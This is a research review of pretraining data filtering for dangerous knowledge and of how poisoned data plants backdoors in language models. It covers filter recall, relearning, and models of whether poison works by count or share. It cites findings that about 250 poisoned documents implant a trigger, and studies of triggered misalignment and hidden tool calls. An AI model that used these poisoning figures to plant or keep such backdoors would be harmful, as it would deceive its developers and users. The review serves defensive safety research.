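Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, using a score that combines precision and recall:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

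A large model that followed written instructions scored 0.96, but running it over all the pretraining data would have cost too much. The researchers chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. That score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't determine how much harmful text the filter would miss. If precision and recall were both 94%, the filter would miss 6% of the harmful documents, but if recall were 99% and precision just under 90%, it would miss 1%.

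The scores also came from documents that language models had written for the test, and they were a poor guide to real data. A model trained on data filtered with the large model as a second check did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though the second check should have made the filter more accurate.

With the chosen filter, accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over chance. General knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly at that setting, while results in mathematics were noisy. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 46% of their model's lead on the full set of biology questions. Their unfiltered model scored much higher, at 52.8%, so there was more knowledge for filtering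 to remove.

Chen and colleagues took extra documents from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. They also tried different cutoffs for the harmfulness score, which changed both the amount and the share of harmful text left after filtering.

### Removing individual tokens

A document on another topic may contain a few sentences of dangerous knowledge. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the rest of the document with them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that removes only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology.

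They compared two versions. In one, the model read the medical tokens but received no training on predicting them. In the other, a placeholder also replaced each medical token, so the model never read it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on compute-optimal amounts of data, and measured the effect as a slowdown:

**compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well**

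For the largest model, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. In compute-optimal training, a slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model five or six times smaller, trained on correspondingly less data. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model more than 80 times smaller, which is smaller than any model in the experiment, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the data.

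Other tests support the main finding. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall, although token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology. When answering medical questions in their own words, models trained with token filtering gave far fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model, and document filtering had a weaker effect.

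The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. The training data grew about 30-fold between the smallest and largest models, and the same classifier filtered all of it. The share of medical tokens left after filtering therefore stayed about the same, while their number grew about 30-fold. The larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts, whereas they should have caught up if a fixed number of medical tokens were enough to teach a model medicine.

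The filtered models still became better at predicting medical text as they grew, but they improved more slowly than the unfiltered models. The slowdown compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one, so it doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters.

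### Small labelling errors

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier agreed with their reference labels 89% of the time. To see what a worse classifier would do, they flipped some of its labels at random, marking medical tokens as harmless and harmless ones as medical. If *a* is the original accuracy and *r* is the fraction of flipped labels, the new error rate is:

**error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)**

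Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Further errors did less additional damage, and the slowdown followed a power law.

An invented example helps explain the steep start. Suppose the classifier originally missed 2% of medical tokens. Flipping 5% of all labels raises the overall error rate by about a third, from 11% to about 15%. But it raises the fraction of missed medical tokens from 2% to 6.8%, so the model trains on more than three times as much medical text. Later increases matter less because the model has already trained on plenty of medical text.

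A real classifier's errors aren't random, so filtering with one could work better or worse than this experiment suggests. Random flips leave scattered tokens from every medical topic. A real classifier may catch nearly all of one topic and miss most of another, in which case its overall recall would be a poor predictor of what the model can learn. The study also used classifiers with more realistic flaws. When the researchers trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, filtering became only slightly less effective.

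A developer with a poor classifier can still remove nearly all the target text by using a very low cut-off, but this also removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford tested cut-offs that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, in models with up to 521 million parameters. At any one size, removing more text made the models worse at everything. As the models grew, however, the filters that removed the most text gave some of the best combinations of poor medical and good general performance. Larger models could learn general skills from the harmless text that remained, but had almost no medical text to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist is a practical example of this approach. Most of the documents it removed were probably harmless, and general skills hardly suffered.

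### Leaving some target text unlabelled

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the harm from text that the classifier misses, rather than catch more of it. Their method reserves a small part of the model's parameters for the target subject. Text labelled as target can change only those parameters, and the model trains on some of the text known to be harmless with those parameters switched off. The rest of the text, including any target text that the classifier missed, can change all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should delete the target knowledge.

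The researchers first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They knew the language of every story, so they could leave an exact fraction of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much Spanish the rest of the model still learned, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish. They then calculated:

**leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens**

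In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.0067 (965,000 divided by 144 million). For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more.

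Unlabelled Spanish seems to have changed mainly the reserved parameters because the model had already started to store Spanish there. In a test without any labels, Spanish text had a much stronger effect on the reserved parameters than English text did. However, Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English. Dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so a model may not separate the two as cleanly.

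In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with two simpler filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain some biology. The table gives the percentage by which an unfiltered model could cut its training compute and still match each model. A negative figure means it would need more.

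| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove related articles too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserve parameters for biology | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Removing the related articles greatly reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects but barely reduced knowledge of biology any further. Both filters improved performance on other subjects because the models spent more of their training on those subjects. The reserved-parameter method removed the most biology knowledge but slightly reduced general performance.

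The 95% reduction for the simpler filter is equivalent to a 20-fold slowdown, not far from the 30-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford found for removing documents with a larger model. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the subjects and datasets were different.

### Whether filters must improve as models grow

Shilov and colleagues argue that their method should work better in larger models, while ordinary filters must become more accurate to give the same protection. They cite Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stays roughly constant with scale. If the number of harmful examples decides what a model learns, a filter that always misses 2% of the target text will, as the training set grows, eventually miss enough to teach the model that material.

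The paper's leakage figures can't support the second half of this argument, that filtering gets worse with scale. An ordinary filter has a leakage of exactly 1 at every model size by definition, because an ordinary model trains normally on whatever text the filter missed. The figures show only that the new method improves with scale.

The backdoor results are weak evidence too, because a backdoor is one association, while the scientific documents a filter misses teach many separate facts. Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies also showed that repetition alone may not teach a model a fact. The table below shows how the text left after filtering changed in each experiment.

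| Experiment | What changed | Leftover count | Leftover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Type of filter | Fell with stricter filters | Fell with stricter filters |
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | Cut-off of the filter | Fell with stricter filters | Fell with stricter filters |
| Rathi and Radford, label errors | Fraction of flipped labels | Rose | Rose |
| Rathi and Radford, scale | Model and dataset size | Rose about 30-fold | About constant |
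| Shilov and colleagues, Spanish stories | Fraction of unlabelled Spanish | Rose | Rose |
| Shilov and colleagues, scale | Model and dataset size | Rose about eightfold | About constant |

None of these experiments tested dilution directly by keeping the leftover harmful text fixed while adding harmless data. The two scale experiments held the harmful share roughly constant, but model size rose along with the number of harmful examples.

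Shilov and colleagues could still be right, but for a different reason. Gu and colleagues' power law for single facts also implies that, in compute-optimal training, the number of copies a model needs to learn a fact stays nearly constant as the model grows. A filter with fixed recall misses more copies of each fact as the dataset grows, so a larger model would learn more of the facts that get past the filter.

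The two explanations imply different results when developers add data without making the model larger. If facts follow a frequency threshold, a filter with the same recall should give about the same protection, because each leftover fact's share of the data doesn't change. If facts follow the rule for backdoors, the filter's recall would have to improve to give the same protection.

Rathi and Radford's result is compatible with either explanation. A larger filtered model may learn more from the leftover text and still fall further behind an unfiltered model trained on all the text. Safety depends mainly on whether the filtered model knows enough to be dangerous, which a comparison with an unfiltered model doesn't show. The researchers gave medical exams only to their largest models, so the scores can't show how a filtered model's medical knowledge changes with scale.

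### Filtering for quality at high compute

Developers also filter out low-quality text, such as spam and garbled pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample once they had trained on it for long enough.

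For a sample of 240 trillion tokens, they project that training without the filter would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs at the time. The study concerns filtering for quality and measured how well models predict ordinary text, so it doesn't show that filters for dangerous knowledge stop working at high compute.

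One of its experiments does bear on dilution. The researchers kept the original web text fixed and added documents made of random strings of letters. This made the smallest model permanently worse, but harmed larger models less. Larger models seem better at learning from useful text when junk surrounds it, and the same could apply to dangerous text that a filter has missed. The comparison is loose, because Mohri and colleagues trained the models on the same text many times and didn't test whether the models learned rare facts.

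The results also suggest that a filter with low precision could become a problem when training data is scarce. Rathi and Radford's larger models performed well despite the loss of harmless text, but they weren't short of data. A developer who has already used most of the available web text may find it harder to give up 8% of the documents.

### Relearning after filtering

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, so a filter may only delay someone who wants to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 scientific papers from the target field. The models went through the papers twice, training for 10,000 steps on a total of 305 million tokens. EleutherAI, which led the work, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that all the models improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.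 Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. A small amount of fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia, removed its protection. This difference from the filtered models suggests that they lacked the knowledge, whereas circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

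O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much training. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be collecting good data, since creating the WMDP question sets and the accompanying papers cost over $200,000. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment gives some idea of how much data is necessary. A model trained without biology articles needed about 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model, and one trained without related articles needed 92 million. The full dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning took roughly two-thirds as much text as the original training provided. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representation of a subject, caught up after 13 million.

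Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the type of filter. Rathi and Radford found that their 1.8-billion-parameter models needed 13 times as much text to relearn after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Larger models also needed less text to relearn, relative to the compute used for their original training.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web may therefore find the information that was filtered out of its training data.

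Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They show mathematically that removing all information about a subject can't guarantee slow relearning, because two models with equally little information about it may learn it at very different speeds.

One of their examples is a model with a single parameter, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is always *x*, and the model predicts *a* × *x*. When *a* is 0, every prediction is 0, so the predictions contain no information about the correct answers. The error is:

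**error = ½(a − 1)²**

One gradient step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1 and makes every answer correct. One step is enough because the input already provides everything the model needs. Similarly, a language model trained on filtered data may have learned enough general biology to pick up the missing parts quickly.

Rosati and colleagues also retested O'Brien and colleagues' models after changing how quickly they learned, but not how they answered. After this change, a filtered model learned the questions used for fine-tuning about as well as the original unfiltered model, and an unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have done little or nothing to slow relearning.

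The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the altered filtered model averaged 54% and the original unfiltered model averaged 60%. The alteration narrowed the gap from 15 points to 6, but may not have closed it. Each average comes from three runs, which varied by several points and lasted fewer than 300 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. The mathematical result is more certain, and Rosati and colleagues describe it as a limit on what a developer can guarantee, not as evidence that filtering is useless.

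## Mathematical models of when count or share matters

The filtering experiments couldn't show whether the effect of the text that a filter misses depends on its count or its share. Mathematical models give a reason to expect one or the other. Researchers have modelled three outcomes: recall of separate facts, backdoors with a trigger, and loss of overall quality.

### Facts that compete for capacity

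Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds in their biography experiments by treating a fully trained model as an ideal learner that can store a limited number of bits of information about its training data and uses them to lower its average prediction error as much as possible. They assume that the facts are random and independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another, and that the web text contains none of these facts.

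Suppose that facts make up a share *r* of the training text, and that each fact comes up with probability *p* within that share. A stored bit about a fact saves one bit of error each time the fact comes up, so on average:

**benefit of one more bit about facts = r × p**

Web text has diminishing returns, because an ideal learner stores the most useful patterns first. Its prediction error falls roughly as a power of capacity, so with a capacity of *M* bits the part of the error that more capacity could remove is A × M^(−α), where A and α are positive constants. The slope of this curve gives the benefit of extra capacity:

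**benefit of one more bit about web text = (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α − 1)**

Facts are worth storing only if their benefit exceeds that of web text. When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, and facts become worth storing at:

**critical share ≈ A × α ÷ (p × M^(α + 1))**

Multiplying both sides by *p* shows that a single fact's frequency in the whole dataset, *r* × *p*, must exceed a threshold inversely proportional to M^(α + 1). These formulas don't include the length of training, so repeating a fact more often at the same frequency makes no difference.

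The exponent is a good test of the theory because α describes web text alone. Gu and colleagues measured how error on web text fell with model size and found an α of about 0.283. The threshold frequency for biographies should therefore fall with an exponent of 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. Making a model ten times as large should lower the threshold by a factor of 19, whereas the measured exponent implies a factor of 14.

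The theory also explains why recall rises so suddenly. Each bit of capacity used for facts brings the same benefit until the model has stored them all, so once facts are worth storing, all further capacity goes to them. The biographies would fill only about 7% of the 410-million-parameter model's estimated capacity, so the formulas imply that it should go from storing none of them to all of them as their share rises from, for example, 30% to 32%. The experiments could not check this because they tested no shares between 30% and 40%. Recall in the 70-million-parameter model rose more gradually than the same calculation suggests, perhaps because its training was too short to reach the ideal allocation.

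The theory's main gap is that it describes the finished model but not how soon the model learns the facts. At shares above 40%, that time depended on the number of exposures. Gu and colleagues also expect thresholds to be less obvious in real datasets, which mix facts and more complex ideas that may each have a different threshold frequency.

The theory doesn't explain the backdoor results either. When Souly and colleagues varied the amount of data for a single model size, a backdoor that failed at a higher frequency succeeded at a lower one, which could not happen if frequency alone decided the outcome.

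A rival theory attributes such thresholds to the speed of learning instead of storage space. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that some abilities appear only when the last missing parts of a circuit inside the model line up by chance. The rate at which this happens is:

**rate = sites × attempts × drive × e^(−βK) − destruction**

K is the number of missing parts, and β measures how much each missing part slows the process. The "drive" comes from the training data and is zero when relevant examples fall below a minimum share of each batch. In experiments with small Pythia models, an ability appeared in all 10 runs above this minimum and in none of the 12 below it.

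In this theory, the share that matters is the one in the current batches rather than in training as a whole. The same examples could therefore succeed if a developer packed them into a short stretch, even if their overall share stayed the same. Timing also matters, because models trained too long on other text could no longer form the circuit. However, Dong tested circuits that depend on several parts working together, and storing facts may not require such a circuit.

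### Separating the trigger from the task

Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model for backdoors that grow stronger when a researcher adds clean data. It treats the amount of a trait in each training answer as the sum of two contributions, one from the training task and one from the trigger. The fit includes a penalty on large contributions, which stands for the tendency of a fine-tuned model to stay close to the original. The result is:

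**L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))**

- **L** is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student is expected to show in conversation when the trigger is present.
- **n_p** and **n_c** are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- **q** measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
- **a** and **c** express the penalty as a number of imaginary examples without the trait. The fit behaves as if it included *a* such examples of the task alone and *c* of the trigger alone.

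The model assumes that *c* is much larger than *a*, because a name is a small part of a prompt and the network represents it weakly. It also assumes that the test conversations contain the trigger but not the training task.

The formula has two extreme cases. With poisoned data alone, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the fit divides the trait between them according to the penalties, and the trigger accounts for at most a/(a + c) of it. With unlimited contrast data, the fit rules out the task as the cause. The trigger's contribution is then the average over *n_p* real examples with the trait and *c* imaginary ones without it, or n_p/(n_p + c).

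The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poisoned share | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.25 |

Neither the count nor the share alone is enough to predict the outcome. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L ranges from 0.03 to 0.76 depending on the clean data. At a share of 4.8%, L is 0.24 in the small dataset and 0.76 in the large one.

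Once there is plenty of contrast data, however, L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 10,000 to 100,000 barely changes L. This may explain why Souly and colleagues found that dilution had almost no effect in their GPT-3.5 runs, which all included plenty of contrast data.

Measurements inside the student models support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved the students' internal activity in the direction that an instruction to answer in German moves it. The instruction itself causes a change of size 736. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had moved slightly on every prompt, by 100 with the name Michael and 51 with other names. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had moved by 600 with Michael and very little with other names.

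Several other results don't fit the formula. Without clean data, the formula keeps L near 0.03 however many poisoned examples there are, but Gemma learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone. The formula also predicts that more data of both kinds will strengthen the backdoor. In an experiment with a teacher that became misaligned when the user's name was Michael, the misalignment rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. With the illustrative constants, the formula predicts a rise from 0.75 to 0.98 between these two datasets.

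In a dataset of fixed size, the formula predicts the strongest effect at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q is 1. The peaks that Clarke and colleagues observed at 30% and 35% would require a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for lists of the same kind. The formula also leaves out the training algorithm, yet Gemma learned the German backdoor with the usual algorithm, AdamW, and never with a simpler one, plain SGD. It leaves out the division of data into batches too, so it can't be used to assess Souly and colleagues' idea that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned gradient steps.

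The paper doesn't work out what happens to a trait without a trigger, but the same method gives a simple answer for prompts that resemble the training task:

**fraction of the trait shown = n_p ÷ (n_p + q × n_c + a)**

In a large dataset, *a* has little effect, so the formula depends mainly on the share of harmful examples. The relevant share is among examples that resemble the task, because *q* is near zero for unrelated data. The formula gets the direction of the results on emergent misalignment right but underestimates their size. When Kaczér and colleagues added 270 clean examples to 5,400 bad ones, misalignment fell by 78% to 95%. The formula predicts a fall of about 5%, even with *q* = 1.

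### A model of backdoors without a count

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) describe a backdoor by the share of training examples that are poisoned and the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves an input away from ordinary data. They solved a very small classifier exactly, then tested the pattern on image datasets. If the classifier can't learn new features, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to share^(−1/2), so cutting the share a hundredfold requires a trigger 10 times as strong. If it can learn new features, the strength needed is proportional to share^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong.

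Seddik and Seddik present this result as consistent with the finding that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of documents. The support is limited because their theory assumes unlimited data, so it cannot represent the number of poisoned examples. The share of poisoned documents fell about 22-fold across Souly and colleagues' main pretraining runs. Under the theory, that drop would require a trigger twice as strong, but the trigger stayed the same. The theory can explain why dilution would have a weak effect, but not why it would have no effect.

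### Damage to overall quality

The third model concerns the power law that Halder and colleagues found when they trained models on partly corrupted text:

**quality loss ≈ C × ε^s**

Here ε is the corrupted share, C and *s* are fitted constants, and the quality loss is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with a matched clean model. The exponent *s* was generally not a whole number, which the researchers wanted to explain because most simple theories predict exactly 2.

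A model with a single parameter θ shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the error on clean data is ½θ² and the error on corrupted data is ½(θ − 1)². Clean training alone gives θ = 0. Training on a mixture minimises:

**(1 − ε) × ½θ² + ε × ½(θ − 1)²**

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the error on clean data rises from 0 to ½ε², and doubling the share of corrupted data quadruples this error. The corrupted data moves the parameter in proportion to its share, but the clean error is flat at its minimum, so a small move adds little error. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any smooth model that starts from a well-defined minimum of this kind.

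Heavy-tailed data can break this rule. In such data, rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, while one that sets the limit higher lets corrupted examples do more harm. The best limit depends on how much of the data is corrupted, and balancing the two losses gives:

**s = 2β ÷ (β + γ)**

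β measures how quickly the loss of clean information shrinks as the limit rises, and γ how quickly the influence of corrupted examples grows. When extreme examples carry little information, β is very large and *s* returns to 2. Heavier tails give a lower exponent, so reducing the corrupted share helps less than the smooth theory suggests.

The effect of the corrupted share also depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one version of the solvable model, the exponent is 1 when data is plentiful and 0.5 when there are only a few examples per parameter. Halving the corrupted share would therefore halve the damage when data is plentiful, but reduce it by only 29% when data is scarce. With plentiful data, the corrupted examples push every parameter slightly, and clean examples dilute that push. With scarce data, the corrupted examples don't affect most parameters, but they push a few too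 strongly for clean examples to outweigh.

Halder and colleagues suggest that training time is the limit in language models. With longer training, a model learns rarer clean patterns, but corrupted text also gains more influence. Measurements of a 168-million-parameter model were consistent with the heavy tails that this explanation needs. The explanation still rests on several assumptions, including that the training runs happened to be about the right length for the fractional exponent to appear.

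This power law describes only the models' predictions of clean text. It doesn't measure whether a planted behaviour works, even though the corrupted text in these experiments contained a trigger followed by random characters or French. A backdoor could work perfectly in a model whose clean perplexity had hardly changed. The power law also can't establish a share rule by itself, because the count and the share of corrupted text rose together in these runs.

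### What the models predict as data grows

The three main models give different predictions for a model of fixed size.

| Theory and outcome | Only clean data grows | Everything grows at the same share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity allocation: recall of facts | Recall collapses once each fact is too rare | No change, if training was already long enough |
| Regression: backdoor with a trigger | Contrast data strengthens the backdoor up to a limit, and unrelated data has no effect | The backdoor gets stronger |
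| Power law: loss of overall quality | The loss shrinks | No change in the simple version, but longer training can raise or lower the loss |

Recall could collapse with very little dilution. One of Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter models recalled 74% of the facts about people who each appeared 100 times in 32 billion tokens, or 3.1 times per billion. Adding 8 billion tokens of web text would lower the frequency to 2.5 per billion, at which a similar model recalled about 2%.

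In the regression model, by contrast, L rises from 0.24 to 0.76 when a dataset of 500 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples is made ten times larger. For overall quality, adding clean data until the corrupted share is a tenth of its original value would cut the loss to a hundredth of its original value if the exponent is 2, or to a tenth if it is 1. These figures ignore the effect of longer training.

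When everything grows, the effect on facts depends on what the new text contains. If it repeats the same facts in the same proportion, each fact's frequency stays constant. If it contains new facts, each existing fact becomes rarer, and the model may recall fewer of them even though the share of factual text hasn't changed. A larger model would offset this by lowering the threshold frequency. The regression formula does not predict the effect of model size.

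### When each rule should apply

These predictions concern different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. One inference, which no experiment has tested directly, is that learning depends on the count for distinctive associations that take little capacity to store, and on the share for material that competes for capacity. Learning may require both that something is common enough to be worth storing and that the model trains on it often enough. A simple backdoor takes little capacity and helps predict a long stretch of text, so it could be worth storing even at a very low share, and whether the model learns it would then depend only on the number of exposures.

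A rough calculation supports this. Extrapolating from the biography experiments, a fact should have to appear about twice per billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters to learn it. Souly and colleagues' model of that size did not learn the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents at 17 per billion tokens, but did from 250 at 10 per billion. Both frequencies are well above the threshold for a fact, so it makes sense that the count decided the outcome. The numbers of exposures are also similar. Above the threshold, the 410-million-parameter model reached 70% recall after about 90 exposures per biography, while the backdoor took between 100 and 250 documents.

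General traits such as misalignment would depend on the share of harmful examples for a different reason. They may take little storage, but ordinary clean answers train the model towards the opposite behaviour on the same kinds of prompt.

The hidden tool calls in *SilentCall* help test how simple a behavior must be for the count to matter more than the share. They are much more complex than switching to German, yet the count still predicted success better than the share did. More complex behaviors may therefore require more examples, with the count still the better predictor, at least over the narrow range of clean data in those runs. The required count isn't an exact threshold, since near it the random seed decided whether the backdoor took hold.

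Two experiments could refute the inference. One would train the 600-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about eight times the compute-optimal amount. If the count decides, about 250 poisoned documents should still be enough, even at only 2.5 per billion tokens. If around 2,000 were needed, the share would matter even for an association that takes little capacity to store. If 250 documents failed on a much larger dataset, that would be weaker evidence against the inference, because the documents could then be too rare to be worth storing.

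The other experiment would repeat the biography runs at a share of 20%, but replace the web text with simple, repetitive text that a model can learn using little of its capacity. Almost nothing would then compete with the biographies for capacity, so the model should learn them. If recall stayed near zero, competition for capacity could not be causing the threshold, and an explanation based on the speed of learning, such as Dong's, would become more plausible.

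## How much a filter may miss as training data grows

A developer who has measured a filter's recall still has to decide whether it is high enough. The answer depends on whether the count or the share of the leftover text matters. Suppose a dataset has *T* tokens, target text makes up a fraction *p* of them, and the filter has recall *R*. The amount left after filtering is:

**leftover target tokens = p × T × (1 − R)**

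Dividing by *T* gives a leftover share of about *p* × (1 − *R*), which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If safety requires keeping the share below some limit, the same recall is enough for any amount of data. If it requires keeping the count below a limit *L*, the filter needs:

**required recall = 1 − L ÷ (p × T)**

The permitted miss rate, *L* ÷ (*p* × *T*), is then inversely proportional to *T*. With ten times as much data, the fraction of target text that the filter may miss is a tenth as large.

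In the table's example, target text makes up 0.01% of the data and the limit is 420,000 tokens, the total length of Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. This limit is only an illustration, taken from a backdoor experiment. A model might need far more natural text to learn anything harmful, because natural text isn't written to teach a single association, as the poisoned documents were. The 420,000 tokens were also enough to implant the backdoor, so a cautious developer would set the limit lower even for that backdoor.

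| Training tokens | Target tokens before filtering | Required recall | Test documents needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 1.2 million | 65% | 7 |
| 260 billion | 26 million | 98.4% | 184 |
| 5.93 trillion (Olmo 3) | 593 million | 99.93% | 4,200 |
| 15 trillion | 1.5 billion | 99.97% | 10,700 |
| 45 trillion | 4.5 billion | 99.991% | 32,100 |

If what a model learns depended on the share of harmful examples rather than the number, and the limit were 0.0035% (420,000 tokens in the smallest dataset), a filter with 65% recall would be enough in every row.

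The required dose could also follow a rule between these two. Souly and colleagues' runs at a fixed model size don't strictly exclude a dose that grows with the amount of data to the power 0.66. In that case, a filter for 15 trillion tokens would need 96.9% recall, which allows about 110 times as many misses as the strict count rule does.

The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used for biological threats caught 98% of the targets in their test documents. In this example, catching 98% would be enough to stay within the limit for up to 210 billion training tokens. At 15 trillion, it would leave 30 million target tokens, 71 times the limit.

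A second filter could help. If two filters each miss 2% of the target text and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 0.04%, which is still slightly too much at 15 trillion tokens. Their errors probably overlap, though, because both can miss unusual wording. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added a list of dangerous names to their classifier, so that either could flag a document, the trade-off between safety and usefulness did not consistently improve.

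### Testing for rare misses

The last column of the table assumes a simple test. The developer runs the filter on *n* documents that are known targets and accepts it only if it catches them all. A filter with a true miss rate of *m* passes with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a filter at the permitted limit should have no more than a 5% chance of passing, which requires:

**n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 ÷ m**

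At 15 trillion tokens, the permitted miss rate is 0.028%, so the test needs roughly 10,700 documents, and the filter must catch all of them. Even a filter with half the permitted miss rate would pass only 22% of the time. A test that allowed one miss would need about 16,900 documents for the same confidence.

Finding the target documents is harder than running the test. If one document in 10,000 is a target, a random sample would need about 107 million documents to include 10,700 targets. People or a better classifier would have to label all of them without relying on the filter being tested. Scientific papers and synthetic documents are easier to collect, but they may be easier for the filter to catch than a forum post on the same subject.

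The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless document in 1,000 as a target, those mistakes could outnumber the real targets in the sample ten to one. A filter with 99.97% recall overall could still have a gap in a rare language or on one small topic.

### The size of current training sets

Fifteen trillion tokens is no longer an unusually large training set. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* lists 23 trillion for Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and 45 trillion in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The 45 trillion includes seven times as much text-only data as data with images.

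Developers can train on parts of their data more than once, so some of these tokens may be repeats. Any target text in those parts repeats as well, so *T* should include every pass.

Applying the count rule at this scale requires extrapolating even further than for Olmo 3. In 45 trillion tokens, 250 documents would lie 180 billion tokens apart, more than 170 times the widest spacing in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

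The leading American companies reveal less about the size of their datasets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using an official template that asks for a size range. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI ticked that box in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Maynard, who collects these summaries, found the same box ticked in six of 11, including those for Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters. Under the count rule, a dataset of 100 trillion tokens would need a filter with one-tenth the miss rate of a filter for 10 trillion, and an outsider can't tell from the summaries which rate applies.

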